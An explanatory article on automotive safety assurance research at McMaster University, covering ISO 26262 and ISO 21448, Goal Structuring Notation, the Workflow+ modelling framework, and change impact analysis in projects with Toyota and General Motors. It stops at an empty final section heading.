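# Richard Paige's work on automotive safety assurance with Alan Wassyng and Mark Lawford at McMaster University

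## The researchers, the safety standards and the problem of changing vehicles

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a product's risks are acceptably low. In a modern car, much of that work concerns the software that controls the brakes, steering and powertrain. In a vehicle with driving automation, software also interprets data from the cameras and radar. Richard Paige, Alan Wassyng and Mark Lawford, software engineering professors at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, study how a carmaker can argue convincingly that such a vehicle is safe and keep the argument sound when the vehicle changes. Their main joint product is Workflow+, a framework for modelling safety work and its evidence.

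All three belong to the McMaster Centre for Software Certification (McSCert), which Wassyng and Lawford founded with Tom Maibaum in 2009. Wassyng and Lawford both worked on nuclear safety software before turning to cars. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) biography *Alan Wassyng*, Wassyng led one of the teams that turned the code of the first digital shutdown system at Ontario's Darlington nuclear station into function tables for verification, a step the station needed for its operating licence. Lawford spent 1997 and 1998 on the formal verification of Darlington's shutdown software, according to his home page, *Mark Lawford*. Paige's background is in model-driven engineering, in which engineers describe a system in structured models that software tools can check, compare and transform. Before moving to McMaster in January 2019, he worked at the University of York in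 England, where he helped develop Epsilon, a set of tools for managing such models. Epsilon's users include Rolls-Royce and NASA, according to McMaster University's page *Dr. Richard Paige*. Paige now chairs the Department of Computing and Software. Lawford directs the centre, though Paige became director in 2020 and some university pages still list him in that post. Wassyng, the centre's first director, is a professor in the same department.

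Wassyng and Lawford wrote the paper that founded Workflow+ with Diskin and Annable (2019), without Paige. Paige co-wrote later work, including the conference paper *Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Annable, Bayzat and colleagues, 2022), whose first author, Nicholas Annable, was a graduate student at the centre. The publication record therefore does not divide neatly into modelling by Paige and certification by Wassyng and Lawford.

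### What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Carmakers already have plenty of evidence, such as test reports, design reviews and analyses of what happens when a part fails. The assurance case adds a written explanation of how this evidence supports the conclusion that the car is safe, so that other people can challenge the reasoning.

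The idea matters to McSCert, the McMaster group, because the group argues that a rigorous process alone cannot guarantee safety. Regulators and customers usually accept critical software because its makers followed such a process, but McSCert argues that certifiers also need evidence from the code and the documents around it. Certifiers then need to know how much evidence is enough and how different kinds of it combine.

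Many safety engineers draw their assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that breaks a top safety claim into smaller claims until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it. Here is a fragment for a car with automatic emergency braking, reduced to three lines:

- **Claim:** The risk rating for unintended hard braking on a motorway is correct.
- **Subclaims:** The ratings for severity, exposure and controllability are each correct; the overall rating follows from those three.
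- **Evidence:** Signed reviews of the three ratings; a record of the table lookup that gave the overall rating.

In a full diagram, claims are called "goals" and evidence items are called "solutions". A "strategy" box between a claim and its subclaims gives the reason for splitting the claim that way, and other boxes hold context and assumptions. A reviewer who doubts the exposure rating can see at once which claim depends on it.

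The signed review in the fragment shows that a competent person looked at a rating and agreed with it, but not that the rating is right. GSN makes the step from agreement to correctness visible but no stronger. It also leaves the choice of subclaims to the engineer, so two experienced people can draw quite different trees from the same evidence.

### ISO 26262 and hazards caused by faults

The ratings in that fragment come from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It does not cover nominal performance, which is how well the brakes or the camera work when nothing has broken.

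Much of what follows in an ISO 26262 project depends on an early activity, the hazard analysis and risk assessment, which belongs to the concept phase in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). Engineers first define the item under study, say the emergency braking function. They list what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle and pair each hazard with a driving situation. "The car brakes hard for no reason" is a hazard; "the car brakes hard for no reason in dense motorway traffic" is a hazardous event. The engineers then give each hazardous event three ratings:

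- severity, from S0 to S3, for how badly people could be hurt;
- exposure, from E0 to E4, for how often the vehicle is in that situation;
- controllability, from C0 to C3, for how hard it would be for the driver or other people involved to avoid the harm.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous the measures against the event must be. If none of the ratings is zero, a sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough. If the engineers rate the motorway event S3, E4 and C3, the sum is 10, and the braking controller must meet the strictest requirements in the standard. If they can show that the function only ever brakes gently enough for most drivers behind to react, controllability might drop to C2 and the event to ASIL C.

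So a single judgement about human reactions can change how much design, analysis and testing a component needs. A great deal of later paperwork also depends on that judgement but often doesn't refer to it.

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and its replacement is well advanced. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened twelve-week ballots on the drafts of at least two parts. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* includes change management, configuration management and confidence in software tools, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* contains guidelines on the series. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL Solutions forecast that the new edition would come out in 2027. Because the ballots run into January, these two parts cannot be published before that year.

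### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

The same braking function can go wrong with or without a fault in the system. In one car, the controller fails and commands full braking on an empty road. In another, the controller, camera and code all work exactly as designed, but the van ahead has a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors. The recognition software mistakes the photograph for a real cyclist, and the car brakes hard with a lorry behind it.

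The failed controller falls under ISO 26262, and the photograph falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). ISO 21448 defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which means that either the function was inadequately specified or the system performs too poorly in some circumstances even though it has no fault. The standard lists an inability to perceive the environment correctly, a lack of robustness to varied sensor input or weather, and unexpected decisions by an algorithm, and singles out machine learning as an area where these causes matter. It calls the circumstance that sets off the hazard, here the van, a "triggering condition".

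According to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. A carmaker could therefore meet every requirement of ISO 26262 and still build a controller that almost never fails but carries out a dangerous function. For this reason, ISO 21448 treats functional insufficiencies, such as a recogniser being fooled by a photograph, separately, though it concedes that they could be read as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers.

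The two standards also require different evidence. In a hazard analysis under ISO 26262, engineers work through a list of malfunctions and can at least argue that the list is complete. ISO 21448 has one clause for evaluating known scenarios and another for unknown ones, where engineers must estimate the remaining risk from scenarios that nobody thought to test. Its methods include simulation, long-term road testing and monitoring of incidents after the cars are on sale. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention because the car seems to be managing by itself. Attacks by hackers fall instead under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

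The 2022 text of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* is the first full edition and remains current. It replaced a preliminary specification from 2019, extended the scope to every level of driving automation and added a clause on the period after the function goes into use. The second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026 and is much less advanced than the revision of ISO 26262.

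### What the driver contributes to safety

SAE International, an engineering association, defines the levels of driving automation in its J3016 document, which divides the work between the system and the human as follows.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
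| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises the whole time |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop | Need not take over under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Need not take over |

Automatic emergency braking counts as Level 0 because it acts only for a moment, so the scope of ISO 21448 lists emergency intervention systems separately from Levels 1 to 5.

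A person can correct the vehicle's errors up to Level 2 and, with some delay, at Level 3. Safety engineers count this ability when they rate a hazard's controllability. For example, a steering fault that an attentive driver could easily correct might be rated S3, E3 and C1, which add up to 7, or ASIL A. Without a driver, the same fault is rated C3 unless other road users can get out of the way, so the sum rises to 9 and the requirement to ASIL C. Annable, Bayzat and colleagues make the general point about Level 5 that early automated features could rely on a human to take over, while a vehicle without one needs a drastically higher level of safety from its own systems.

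The driver was never a perfect safeguard. ISO 21448's examples of how a hazard can arise include lack of driver attention at Level 2 and mode confusion, where the driver believes a function is on when it is off. Still, even an inattentive driver catches some errors, and at Levels 4 and 5 the safety argument has to account for all errors by other means.

### The argument after the car changes

Carmakers usually develop each model year's vehicle by altering the previous one, and they would like to update the existing safety case in the same way instead of rebuilding it. This is known as incremental assurance. Annable, Bayzat and colleagues call the inability to do it one of the huge hurdles in the field.

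Suppose a carmaker gives next year's model a more steeply raked windscreen to reduce drag and leaves the braking software unchanged. The emergency braking camera looks through that windscreen, and according to ISO 21448, the optical properties of the glass can affect a camera's performance. Last year's evidence about how well the camera recognises pedestrians may therefore no longer hold, although the analysis of electrical faults in the brake controller probably still does. The body engineers who changed the glass may not know that the camera evidence exists, and a supplier may have produced it.

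Finding the affected evidence requires a record that the camera tests depended on the windscreen. Engineers call such recorded links traceability and the search along them change impact analysis. The lines in a GSN diagram run from claims to subclaims and evidence, so the diagram shows a dependency between two distant branches only if somebody drew it. A reader can infer the missing links in a small diagram from the wording of the boxes, but even experienced engineers lose track in an industrial safety case with thousands of connections.

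A carmaker that cannot tell what a change affects can either repeat all the safety work, which is slow and expensive, or reuse the old safety argument and hope the change is as small as it looks. The public summary of *Safety assurance at GM and using model management to support it* (2018), a research grant to Lawford from NSERC, Canada's research council for science and engineering, reports that seemingly minor changes to software or physical design had recently led to safety recalls because subsystems interacted in unforeseen ways. The summary doesn't name the recalls or say how many there were, so it is better evidence of what worried the applicants and their partner, General Motors, than of how often this happens. The question in the summary is when engineers can safely reuse design and safety documents and when they must redo the work.

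When engineers alter an existing system, ISO 26262 lets them tailor the safety lifecycle (the sequence of required activities) to the alteration. But to tailor it correctly, they must already know what the alteration affects.

Since then the interval between changes has shrunk. Carmakers now send new software to vehicles over the air, sometimes many times in the life of one model. Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2024), including Paige and Wassyng, argued in *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates*, slides for a meeting of the Software Certification Consortium, that existing methods would not keep up with the demand. They pointed out that over-the-air updates install with no technician present and that the carmaker must handle many variants of the same product. A safety argument that holds for the test car may fail for one with a different camera. Other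 groups are working on the same problem. In December 2026, idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) announced a German research project, Mod2SDV, that combines automated safety engineering with virtual testing to shorten development cycles.

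## How Workflow+ derives a safety argument from a modelled process

In the windscreen example, the carmaker had no record tying the camera tests to the glass. Workflow+ makes such records part of the safety work. Engineers first model the tasks in the safety process, the data each task uses and produces, and the checks on the results. During a project, they fill in the model with what they did and derive the safety argument from the model's rules. The "plus" refers to links between a task's output and its input, which ordinary block diagrams leave out. For example, a severity rating stays linked to the hazardous event it describes.

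*Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance* (Diskin, Annable and colleagues, 2019) set out the theory before anyone had started on a tool. Annable's master's thesis, *A Model-Based Approach to Formal Assurance Cases* (2020), explained it in plainer terms. Wassyng and Lawford supervised the thesis, and Paige was one of its examiners. Annable did not claim credit for the idea or its mathematics, and wrote that the work would have been impossible without Diskin.

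### The 2019 definition of acceptable safety

McSCert holds that a rigorous process cannot guarantee safety on its own. Certifying the car itself instead would not work either, because nobody can list in advance a finite set of measurements that would establish whether a car is safe among all the drivers, pedestrians and weather it will meet. Diskin and colleagues therefore built on the process and put product checks inside it. If a car must have a certain property, the process must include a task that tests for it.

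They call a system acceptably safe, for a given use and environment, if it meets two conditions. The manufacturer's safety process must be acceptably well defined for systems of that kind, and the manufacturer must have carried it out acceptably well for this system. To make the conditions checkable, they use three models:

- a normative model of the standards, regulations, company manuals and expert knowledge that apply;
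- a metamodel of the manufacturer's own safety process;
- an instance, which records how one project carried out that process.

The instance must conform to the metamodel, and the metamodel must correctly refine the normative model. Conformance means that everything in the instance has a type that the metamodel defines and that the instance satisfies every constraint. Engineers who work with models have used conformance for decades, and existing tools can check it.

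Refinement means adding detail without breaking the original rules. A regulator might require only that the manufacturer simulate part of the system. The manufacturer would then model its own simulation procedure and argue that it does what the regulator intended. In Diskin and colleagues' rough account, each task and data type in the manufacturer's process must map onto one in the normative model, and the mapping must be compatible with that model's constraints. They left the exact relation for future work. The normative model also still has to be built, since they describe it as an imaginary merge of documents that overlap and can contradict one another.

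The paper gives an exact test of whether a project followed its process. It only sketches how to test whether the process was good enough, relying on expert review and experience with similar systems.

### Rating one hazardous event

*Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Annable, Paige and colleagues, models the risk assessment in ISO 26262. The modelled process takes one hazardous event and its possible consequences as input, and has four steps. In the first three, people assign severity, controllability and exposure, in that order. The model attaches exposure to the driving situation instead of the event, which makes sense because how often a car is in dense motorway traffic does not depend on what goes wrong there. In the fourth step, an automatic query looks up the ASIL.

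People review each of the three human steps by judging whether the rating is valid and recording the answer as true or false. The query does not need a review each time it runs, because someone certifies once that it gives the right output for correct inputs, much as one would certify a compiler.

In the hazardous event from the previous section, a car brakes hard for no reason in dense motorway traffic. Suppose the engineers rate this event S3, E4 and C2 (these ratings are illustrative and not from the paper). The sum is 9, so the query returns ASIL C. The instance must then satisfy the following constraints.

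| Data in the instance | Structural constraint | Validity constraint | Derived claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity S3 | The event has exactly one severity rating | A review approved it | Severity is correct |
| Exposure E4 | The situation has exactly one exposure rating | A review approved it | Exposure is correct |
| Controllability C2 | The event has exactly one controllability rating | A review approved it | Controllability is correct |
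| ASIL C | The event has exactly one ASIL | None, because the query has its own certificate | The ASIL is correct |

A tool can check the structural constraints without using any knowledge of cars. It can detect that a severity rating is missing, but not that a rating of S1 should be S3. Annable's thesis gives a similar example of a bakery whose rules require 1.5 times as much flour as water. A tool can verify the ratio from the bakery's records, but the records may not match what went into the bowl, and a baker can still mix the right amounts badly, so an experienced baker has to judge the result.

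The validity constraint lets a tool check the result of that judgement. The metamodel gives each rating an entry called "Valid?", which the reviewers fill in, and requires the entry to be true. If the reviewers reject the rating or never look at it, the instance does not conform to the metamodel.

The claim that severity is correct combines the two constraints that a rating exists and that a review approved it. The claim about the ASIL then combines the claims about the three ratings with the certificate for the query. Annable and colleagues say these steps need no separate justification because they are purely logical. That is true if "correct" only means "present and approved", but if it means that the rating fits the real road, the step has the same gap as the signed review in the earlier GSN fragment. Diskin and colleagues acknowledged that some of their steps are little more than definitions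 and that others work only if the review criteria are strict enough.

Suppose the controllability reviewer objects that drivers in dense traffic follow too closely to react. The engineers change C2 to C3, the reviewer approves, and the query now returns ASIL D. If the reviewer had accepted C2, the instance would still have conformed, but the braking controller would have been held to a lower ASIL. The model records who made the decisive judgement and what depends on it, but not which rating is right.

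Stricter reviews would help, and Annable's thesis suggests writing the criteria into the model. When reviewers assess a safety goal, the top-level requirement meant to prevent a hazardous event, they might have to check that:

- it is detailed enough for them to determine its scope and effect;
- it explains why and how it would mitigate the hazard;
- it describes any earlier use against the same hazard;
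- it cites enough references to support the claim.

The thesis also adds reviews of whole lists. A tool can confirm that a project has a set of hazards, but only people can judge whether any hazards are missing from it.

### Why one derivation covers every project

Constraints belong to the metamodel, but a safety case has to be about a particular car. Diskin and colleagues connect the two with a short proof. Let K₀ be the set of constraints that the designers wrote into the metamodel. Each step of the derivation adds one derived constraint, producing K₁, K₂, and so on up to Kₙ, which includes the top safety claim. A step is sound if every possible instance that satisfies the old set also satisfies the new one. If every step is sound, any instance that satisfies K₀ also satisfies Kₙ.

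The proof doesn't refer to a particular car, so once the designers have shown that "present" and "approved" together give "correct", the result holds for any hazardous event in any project that uses the metamodel. A project with 400 hazardous events still needs 400 sets of ratings and reviews, but nobody has to work out the argument 400 times. A tool only has to check the project's instance of the metamodel against the original constraints. If one review is missing, the derivation is still sound, but it doesn't apply to that project until someone carries out the review.

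The proof guarantees only that the conclusion holds if the constraints hold. The conclusion could still be wrong if a constraint is bad or an assumption about what a review achieves is false, and any such flaw would affect every project that used the metamodel.

Because the derivation comes before the project, the metamodel can also act as a template. In *Generating Assurance Cases Using Workflow+ Models* (2022), Annable, Chiang and colleagues, including Paige, described metamodels that guide development and help generate the assurance case. Engineers who like GSN can still view the model as a GSN-like diagram. The group expects templates to reduce confirmation bias, since experts decide what evidence they will need before they see any. *Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the modelling effort as substantial, though engineers do most of it once and use it many times.

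### Keeping system detail in the evidence

If every hazardous event gets its own claim, a project with 400 events has 400 claims about severity alone, and the argument changes whenever the list of events does. In their 2024 slides on over-the-air updates, Annable and colleagues reported that system details had cluttered their arguments and made them harder to reuse, even in a toy example. They now make a single claim about all items of the same kind, such as "every hazardous event has a correct severity rating".

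The details stay in the evidence. The hazard analysis describes how the designers dealt with a hazard, and the test documents contain a test's plan and results. The argument includes only the combined result, for instance that each test had an adequate plan and passed. When the engineers in the braking example change C2 to C3, they change the evidence and the ASIL, but they don't need to reword the claim that every rating and every ASIL is correct.

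The group also moved context, assumptions and any reasoning that new information might overturn out of the main argument and into small local arguments between the evidence and the lowest claims. These follow a style that goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a "warrant" explains why the data support the claim. For the severity rating, the warrant might be that the reviewers had the relevant accident data and the experience to interpret them.

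According to the slides, the shorter argument loses nothing because readers can follow the traceability links to the details. This is true only if the links are complete and readers use them. The main argument will look much the same whether a car was analysed carefully or carelessly, so an assessor has to examine the local arguments and the evidence to tell which.

Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2026), including Paige and Wassyng, turned this experience into principles for structuring information about a system before using it in an argument. In their SAFECOMP 2025 paper, *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments*, they see two main obstacles to sound, understandable arguments that can survive change: the tendency to include unnecessary system detail and the lack of a workable systematic way to generate arguments. They consider the principles relevant to assurance cases in general, not only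 to those that use Workflow+.

According to the 2024 slides, Workflow+ could produce an argument for each process, but it did not prescribe how to combine these arguments to support the top-level claim that the system is safe. The group was considering the Overarching Properties, a scheme from work on aircraft certification with three parts: intent (the specified behaviour is what people need), correctness (the system behaves as specified) and innocuity (anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm). Annable's thesis had already listed three similar conditions for a well-defined safety process.

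### The case against GSN

Much of the group's case against GSN comes from one diagram, which had appeared in the notation's community standard since 2011. The diagram presents an argument that a control system with three hazards is acceptably safe. In one branch, formal verification shows that engineers have eliminated the first hazard. Fault tree analysis, which works out how combinations of failures could cause a hazard, shows that the other two are sufficiently improbable. The other branch contains the claim that the engineers developed the two protection systems with rigour appropriate to the hazards.

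When Diskin and colleagues rebuilt the diagram in Workflow+, they found that the original misplaced the assumption that engineers have identified all the hazards. The original attaches it to the step that divides "we have dealt with every identified hazard" into one claim per hazard. That step doesn't need it, because the identified hazards are just the three on the list. The assumption belongs one level higher, where the argument moves from the identified hazards to the safety of the whole system. If there were a fourth, unnoticed hazard, the claims about the other three could all be true and the system could still be unsafe.

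They also objected to the two parallel branches. A fault tree analysis must account for the protection system, so the work in one branch feeds into the other, but the diagram has no line to show it. The diagram also uses a single evidence box for both fault tree analyses, although engineers could do one properly and the other badly.

The misplaced assumption is a mistake, and it had been in print for eight years. It is not dangerous, because the assumption does appear in the diagram and moving it leaves the conclusion unchanged. Diskin and colleagues accepted that the standard's example was simplified to demonstrate the notation. They suggested that such errors could accumulate in large safety cases, which is plausible, but a single teaching example cannot show how often this happens.

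The group makes two broader criticisms based on this analysis. One is the weak traceability described in the previous section, which they attribute to GSN having no symbol for data flow between tasks.

The more serious charge is that GSN creates false confidence. For example, an argument may infer that a system is safe because engineers have identified every hazard and protected against each one. If a hazard is anything that could make the system unsafe, this inference holds by definition, however good or bad the engineering is. The team still needs to justify, from experience, that its way of finding hazards and protecting against them works. GSN has boxes for strategies and justifications, but authors can leave them out, and Diskin and colleagues say the resulting diagrams "fake logical inference".

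Diskin and colleagues wrote that Workflow+'s formal derivation does not address this problem either, and that the solution is to show that the process correctly refines the normative model, but they left that relation undefined. In Annable's thesis, every derivation step has the same stock justification, that the underlying constraints are sufficient for the derived claim. Annable also left better justifications for future work. At that stage, Workflow+ made it easier than GSN did to see where a justification was missing, but it did not provide one.

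### Replies from model-based GSN

Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), who describe themselves as the originators of GSN, partly agree about traceability. In *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, they concede that GSN has no built-in link from an evidence box to the actual test report or design file. But software can add one. In one approach, an expert writes a reusable GSN pattern with gaps, a "weaving model" connects each gap to the matching part of the design model, and a program fills in the pattern from the design data.

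Paige helped to develop this approach and, while still at York, published it with Hawkins and others in 2015 as *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design*. *Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* cites that paper and accepts that GSN can be integrated with development in this way. It predicts that Workflow+ will scale better and suit change impact analysis better, but gives no measurements to support this.

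Wei, Kelly and colleagues recommend a newer standard, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, which includes links from evidence to engineering files and can represent GSN arguments. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) used it to build a prototype tool, which they tried on an autonomous underwater vehicle. Their assurance case refers directly to design models and machine-checked proofs, and the tool can trace a change in an engineering file to the parts of the argument that depend on it. In *Safety Case Generation by Model-based Engineering*, Yan, Foster and Habli reviewed other techniques for generating safety cases from system models. The criticism that GSN has weak traceability therefore applies to the drawing notation, but not to the model-based tools built around it.

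With a weaving model, an expert designs the structure of the argument and the software fills in the details. In Workflow+, the argument follows from the constraints on the process, so two teams that use the same metamodel should arrive at the same argument. The metamodel's designers still need the expertise of a good GSN author, because they decide which tasks, constraints and reviews to include.

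In response to the concern about false confidence, GSN's defenders need not claim that their diagrams are proofs. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, treats most safety arguments as inductive, meaning that the evidence makes a claim more probable but not certain. Hawkins also uses Toulmin's scheme, including the warrant, to strengthen such arguments. Diskin and colleagues likewise accept that nobody can formally prove a car safe.

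## What the industrial projects did and found

McMaster began working with carmakers before Workflow+ and without Paige, who was still at York in 2017. That year Wassyng and Lawford published principles, with a Toyota research company, for writing a safety argument before the car exists. Lawford also worked with a team backed by General Motors (GM) on finding which parts of a finished argument a change affects. Both aims carried over into Workflow+.

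### The Toyota template

Chowdhury, Lin and four colleagues wrote *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*. Three of the six were from McMaster and three were from the Toyota InfoTechnology Center in California. Their template is a complete assurance case for a family of products, written before anyone builds them. It specifies the evidence engineers must produce and the criteria for accepting it.

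ISO 26262 mostly specifies what engineers should do and in what order, whereas an assurance case consists of claims. The team turned the tasks into claims using a principle they call "Flip-It", which reverses the order of the tasks. Engineers define the item early and verify the functional safety concept (the requirements that will achieve the safety goals) later. In the argument, the claim about the concept is at the top, supported by the claim that the safety goals are verified, and so on down to the item's definition. Where a result depends on several tasks, one claim has several subclaims. For example, the claim that an ASIL is correct needs subclaims about severity, exposure and controllability, as it later did in Workflow+.

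Under another principle, whenever the argument relies on having found every hazard, the template requires claims that the search was thorough, that its results make further hazards unlikely, and that the people who searched had the right expertise.

The team counted how many of the standard's requirements each principle could handle. Flip-It applied to 218 of 349 core requirements, and the rule about several subclaims applied to 192 of all 519 requirements. They had not yet found a requirement that they could not fit into the template. These counts measure coverage of the standard's text, and nobody compared a safety case built from the template with one built without it. The paper is a demonstration on short extracts, some about adaptive cruise control. Chowdhury (2021), in *Assurance Case Templates*, later addressed how to develop templates and judge their quality.

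### Removing a switch from a sliding door

*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) starts with a finished GSN safety case. Its example, borrowed from ISO 26262, is a power sliding door that may move only when the car is travelling at 15 km/h or less. A controller checks the speed before powering the door. The designers then remove a second switch on the power line, which had cut the power above 15 km/h whatever the controller did.

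An algorithm compares the old and new system models, follows links from the altered parts into the safety case, and gives every element one of three marks:

- **revise**, if its wording may be out of date because it refers to something that changed;
- **recheck**, if the wording can stand but the claim may no longer hold;
- **reuse**, if the change does not affect it.

In the door example, the algorithm marked eight elements for revision and four for rechecking. If the links are complete, it should miss no affected element, but it also flags some that are fine.

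The team proposed six ways to reduce these false alarms. One is to link the individual names inside a claim to the system model, so that an engineer revises only the words "redundant switch" instead of the whole sentence. They calculated that this reduced the effort in the door example from 48 units to 28, counting two units for a revision and one for a recheck. They assumed these unit values and did not time engineers doing the work.

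Some of the other refinements meant to remove false alarms depend on expert judgement. Suppose the designers add "stuck" to the door's two states, open and closed. A claim about what happens when the door "is open" is unaffected, but if the claim was written as "is not closed", it now covers stuck doors too. An expert has to record which kinds of change matter to each link, and a wrong entry can make the tool skip a claim that needed attention.

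The method also could not detect when a new component required a new claim. Kokaly and colleagues planned to validate the method on a large industrial example, and Kokaly (2019) added tools and a case study in a doctoral thesis.

### The General Motors collaboration

The sliding door study had funding from Automotive Partnership Canada and NSERC, "in collaboration with General Motors". A larger project with GM Canada followed, on autonomous and electrified vehicles. McMaster University announced $2 million for it in *McMaster Engineering researchers awarded funding to advance software safety* (2018). Lawford and collaborators received the money from NSERC, Ontario Centres of Excellence and GM Canada. The university said GM Canada wanted to be at the forefront of techniques based on model management, which means handling whole engineering models and the links between them.

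Annable and colleagues wrote in the 2024 slides on over-the-air updates that McSCert had been developing the Workflow+ framework with GM. They thanked ten other collaborators but did not list their employers, so the slides do not show who took part from GM.

In *Assurance of Complex Software-Intensive Systems using WF+*, a conference tutorial from October 2020, Annable, Askarpour and colleagues reported using Workflow+ in an industrial project to analyse safety-critical components of autonomous vehicles and to model the requirements of ISO 26262. Their partners, whom they did not name, said the framework could model ad hoc industrial safety processes systematically and made changes easier to trace. This feedback is encouraging, but it was published by the framework's developers, who gave no figures and did not say what the partners were comparing the framework with. In their 2022 paper on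 generating assurance cases, Annable and colleagues also discussed what they called an initial evaluation in practice.

*Lessons Learned Building a Tool for Workflow+* (2023), by Annable, Chiang and colleagues including Paige, Lawford and Wassyng, is an experience report on developing tools based on Eclipse, an open-source software platform, during a project with "a large automotive OEM" (a carmaker). The carmaker may have been GM, but neither the report's abstract nor the 2024 slides make that connection.

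### Building the editor

The tool's early history is better documented. Chiang's 2021 master's thesis, *Creating An Editor For The Implementation of WorkFlow+*, describes two attempts to build a graphical editor for metamodels, with advice from unnamed industry partners. Chiang's team gave up on the first design after several revisions. They began the second with a narrower problem, how to connect tasks to data, and got a working editor.

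Chiang tested it by modelling the hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO 26262, parts of which were difficult to turn into a model. One clause did little more than mark the start of the analysis, and Chiang was unsure what its input and output data should be. Another requires engineers to define hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, which Chiang interpreted as a check on earlier work and modelled as a review. The standard also left the boundary of the item open to interpretation. Two teams could reasonably make these choices differently, and the choices affect the argument in Workflow+.

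The first version of the model was not detailed enough to show which task produced which output. Chiang split the tasks up, which made the links clear but crowded the diagram. The editor could hide the smaller elements, but a user who wanted them back had to resize and rearrange the boxes by hand.

The 2021 editor could draw a plan for safety work but could not yet derive claims from it, display them in a GSN-like view or fill in the plan for a particular product. It also could not help update an assurance case after a change. Chiang's evaluation consisted of software tests and the modelling exercise, with no user study. By 2024, Annable and colleagues were describing instances that could be kept in tools engineers already use, such as spreadsheets, the modelling program Simulink and the safety analysis program Medini Analyze.

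### Following one altered hazard

The general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, requires a change impact analysis when a modification affects an earlier phase of the work. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) reported in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* that the analysis must determine which software modules the change affects and which safety activities engineers must repeat. Workflow+ should be especially useful for finding the activities to repeat, because its models include activities as well as data.

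As an invented example, suppose the emergency braking function used to brake only gently on motorways, and a software update allows full force. The hazard changes from "the car brakes gently for no reason" to "the car brakes hard for no reason". In dense motorway traffic, the old hazard was rated S3, E4 and C2, which gave ASIL C.

1. The engineers record the new hazard. The tool follows its links to every hazardous event that includes it, among them the one in motorway traffic.
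2. From that event, the tool reaches the severity and controllability ratings and flags both. It leaves exposure alone, because the driving situation has not changed.
3. The tool also flags the reviews of those two ratings, since the reviewers approved them for gentle braking. The claims that the ratings and the ASIL are correct lose their support.
4. The tool directs the engineers to the tasks that produced the flagged ratings. They keep severity at S3 but raise controllability to C3, the reviewers approve, and the query returns ASIL D.
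5. The higher ASIL is a further change, so the engineers follow its links to the requirements for the braking controller and to the tests that had been good enough for ASIL C.

If the engineers had found that C2 still applied, the ASIL would have stayed at C and step 5 would have been unnecessary. They would still have had to check that the safety goal covered harder braking.

If nobody had linked the event to its controllability rating, the tool would have left the C2 rating and its old approval in place. The paperwork would have looked complete because the instance still conformed to the metamodel, and the carmaker would have endangered people by selling a car with full-force braking and a controller built to ASIL C.

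A false alarm is less serious but still costs money. If the three ratings had shared a single entry in the model, the tool would have flagged exposure as well, and the engineers would have reassessed the density of motorway traffic for no reason. In a project with hundreds of hazardous events, this wasted work adds up. False alarms could also make people careless about flags that matter. Kokaly and colleagues report that information overload was the second most common difficulty in the study by Borg and colleagues, which also estimated that engineers spend 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis.

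Annable and colleagues expect detailed traceability to reduce both kinds of error. But in this example the engineers already knew that the hazard had changed. Working that out from a design change requires hazard analysis, an earlier stage that Aoanan (2021) addressed in *A Systematic Approach to Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP)*, a thesis that Wassyng and Lawford supervised. In a HAZOP, a team of specialists looks for hazards in a design, often without recording how it reached its results. Aoanan's HAZOP+ keeps the intermediate steps so that Workflow+ can model them. Aoanan compared it with a traditional HAZOP on a lane keeping feature and reported several benefits, though the abstract does not quantify them. The thesis also describes an extension for repeating only part of the analysis after a change.

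Kokaly later joined Annable, Lawford, Paige, Wassyng and others to apply Workflow+ to this problem. *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (Annable, Askarpour et al., 2024), presented at the safety conference SAFECOMP, demonstrated how the links in Workflow+ can support impact analysis for vehicles developed incrementally. The abstract does not include counts of missed effects or false alarms, or an estimate of time saved. Researchers could measure these by introducing changes with known effects into a finished vehicle project and comparing what Workflow+ flags with what engineers find by their usual methods. The nearest published figure is the sliding door calculation, which comes from an earlier method applied to a textbook example.

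### The plan for over-the-air updates

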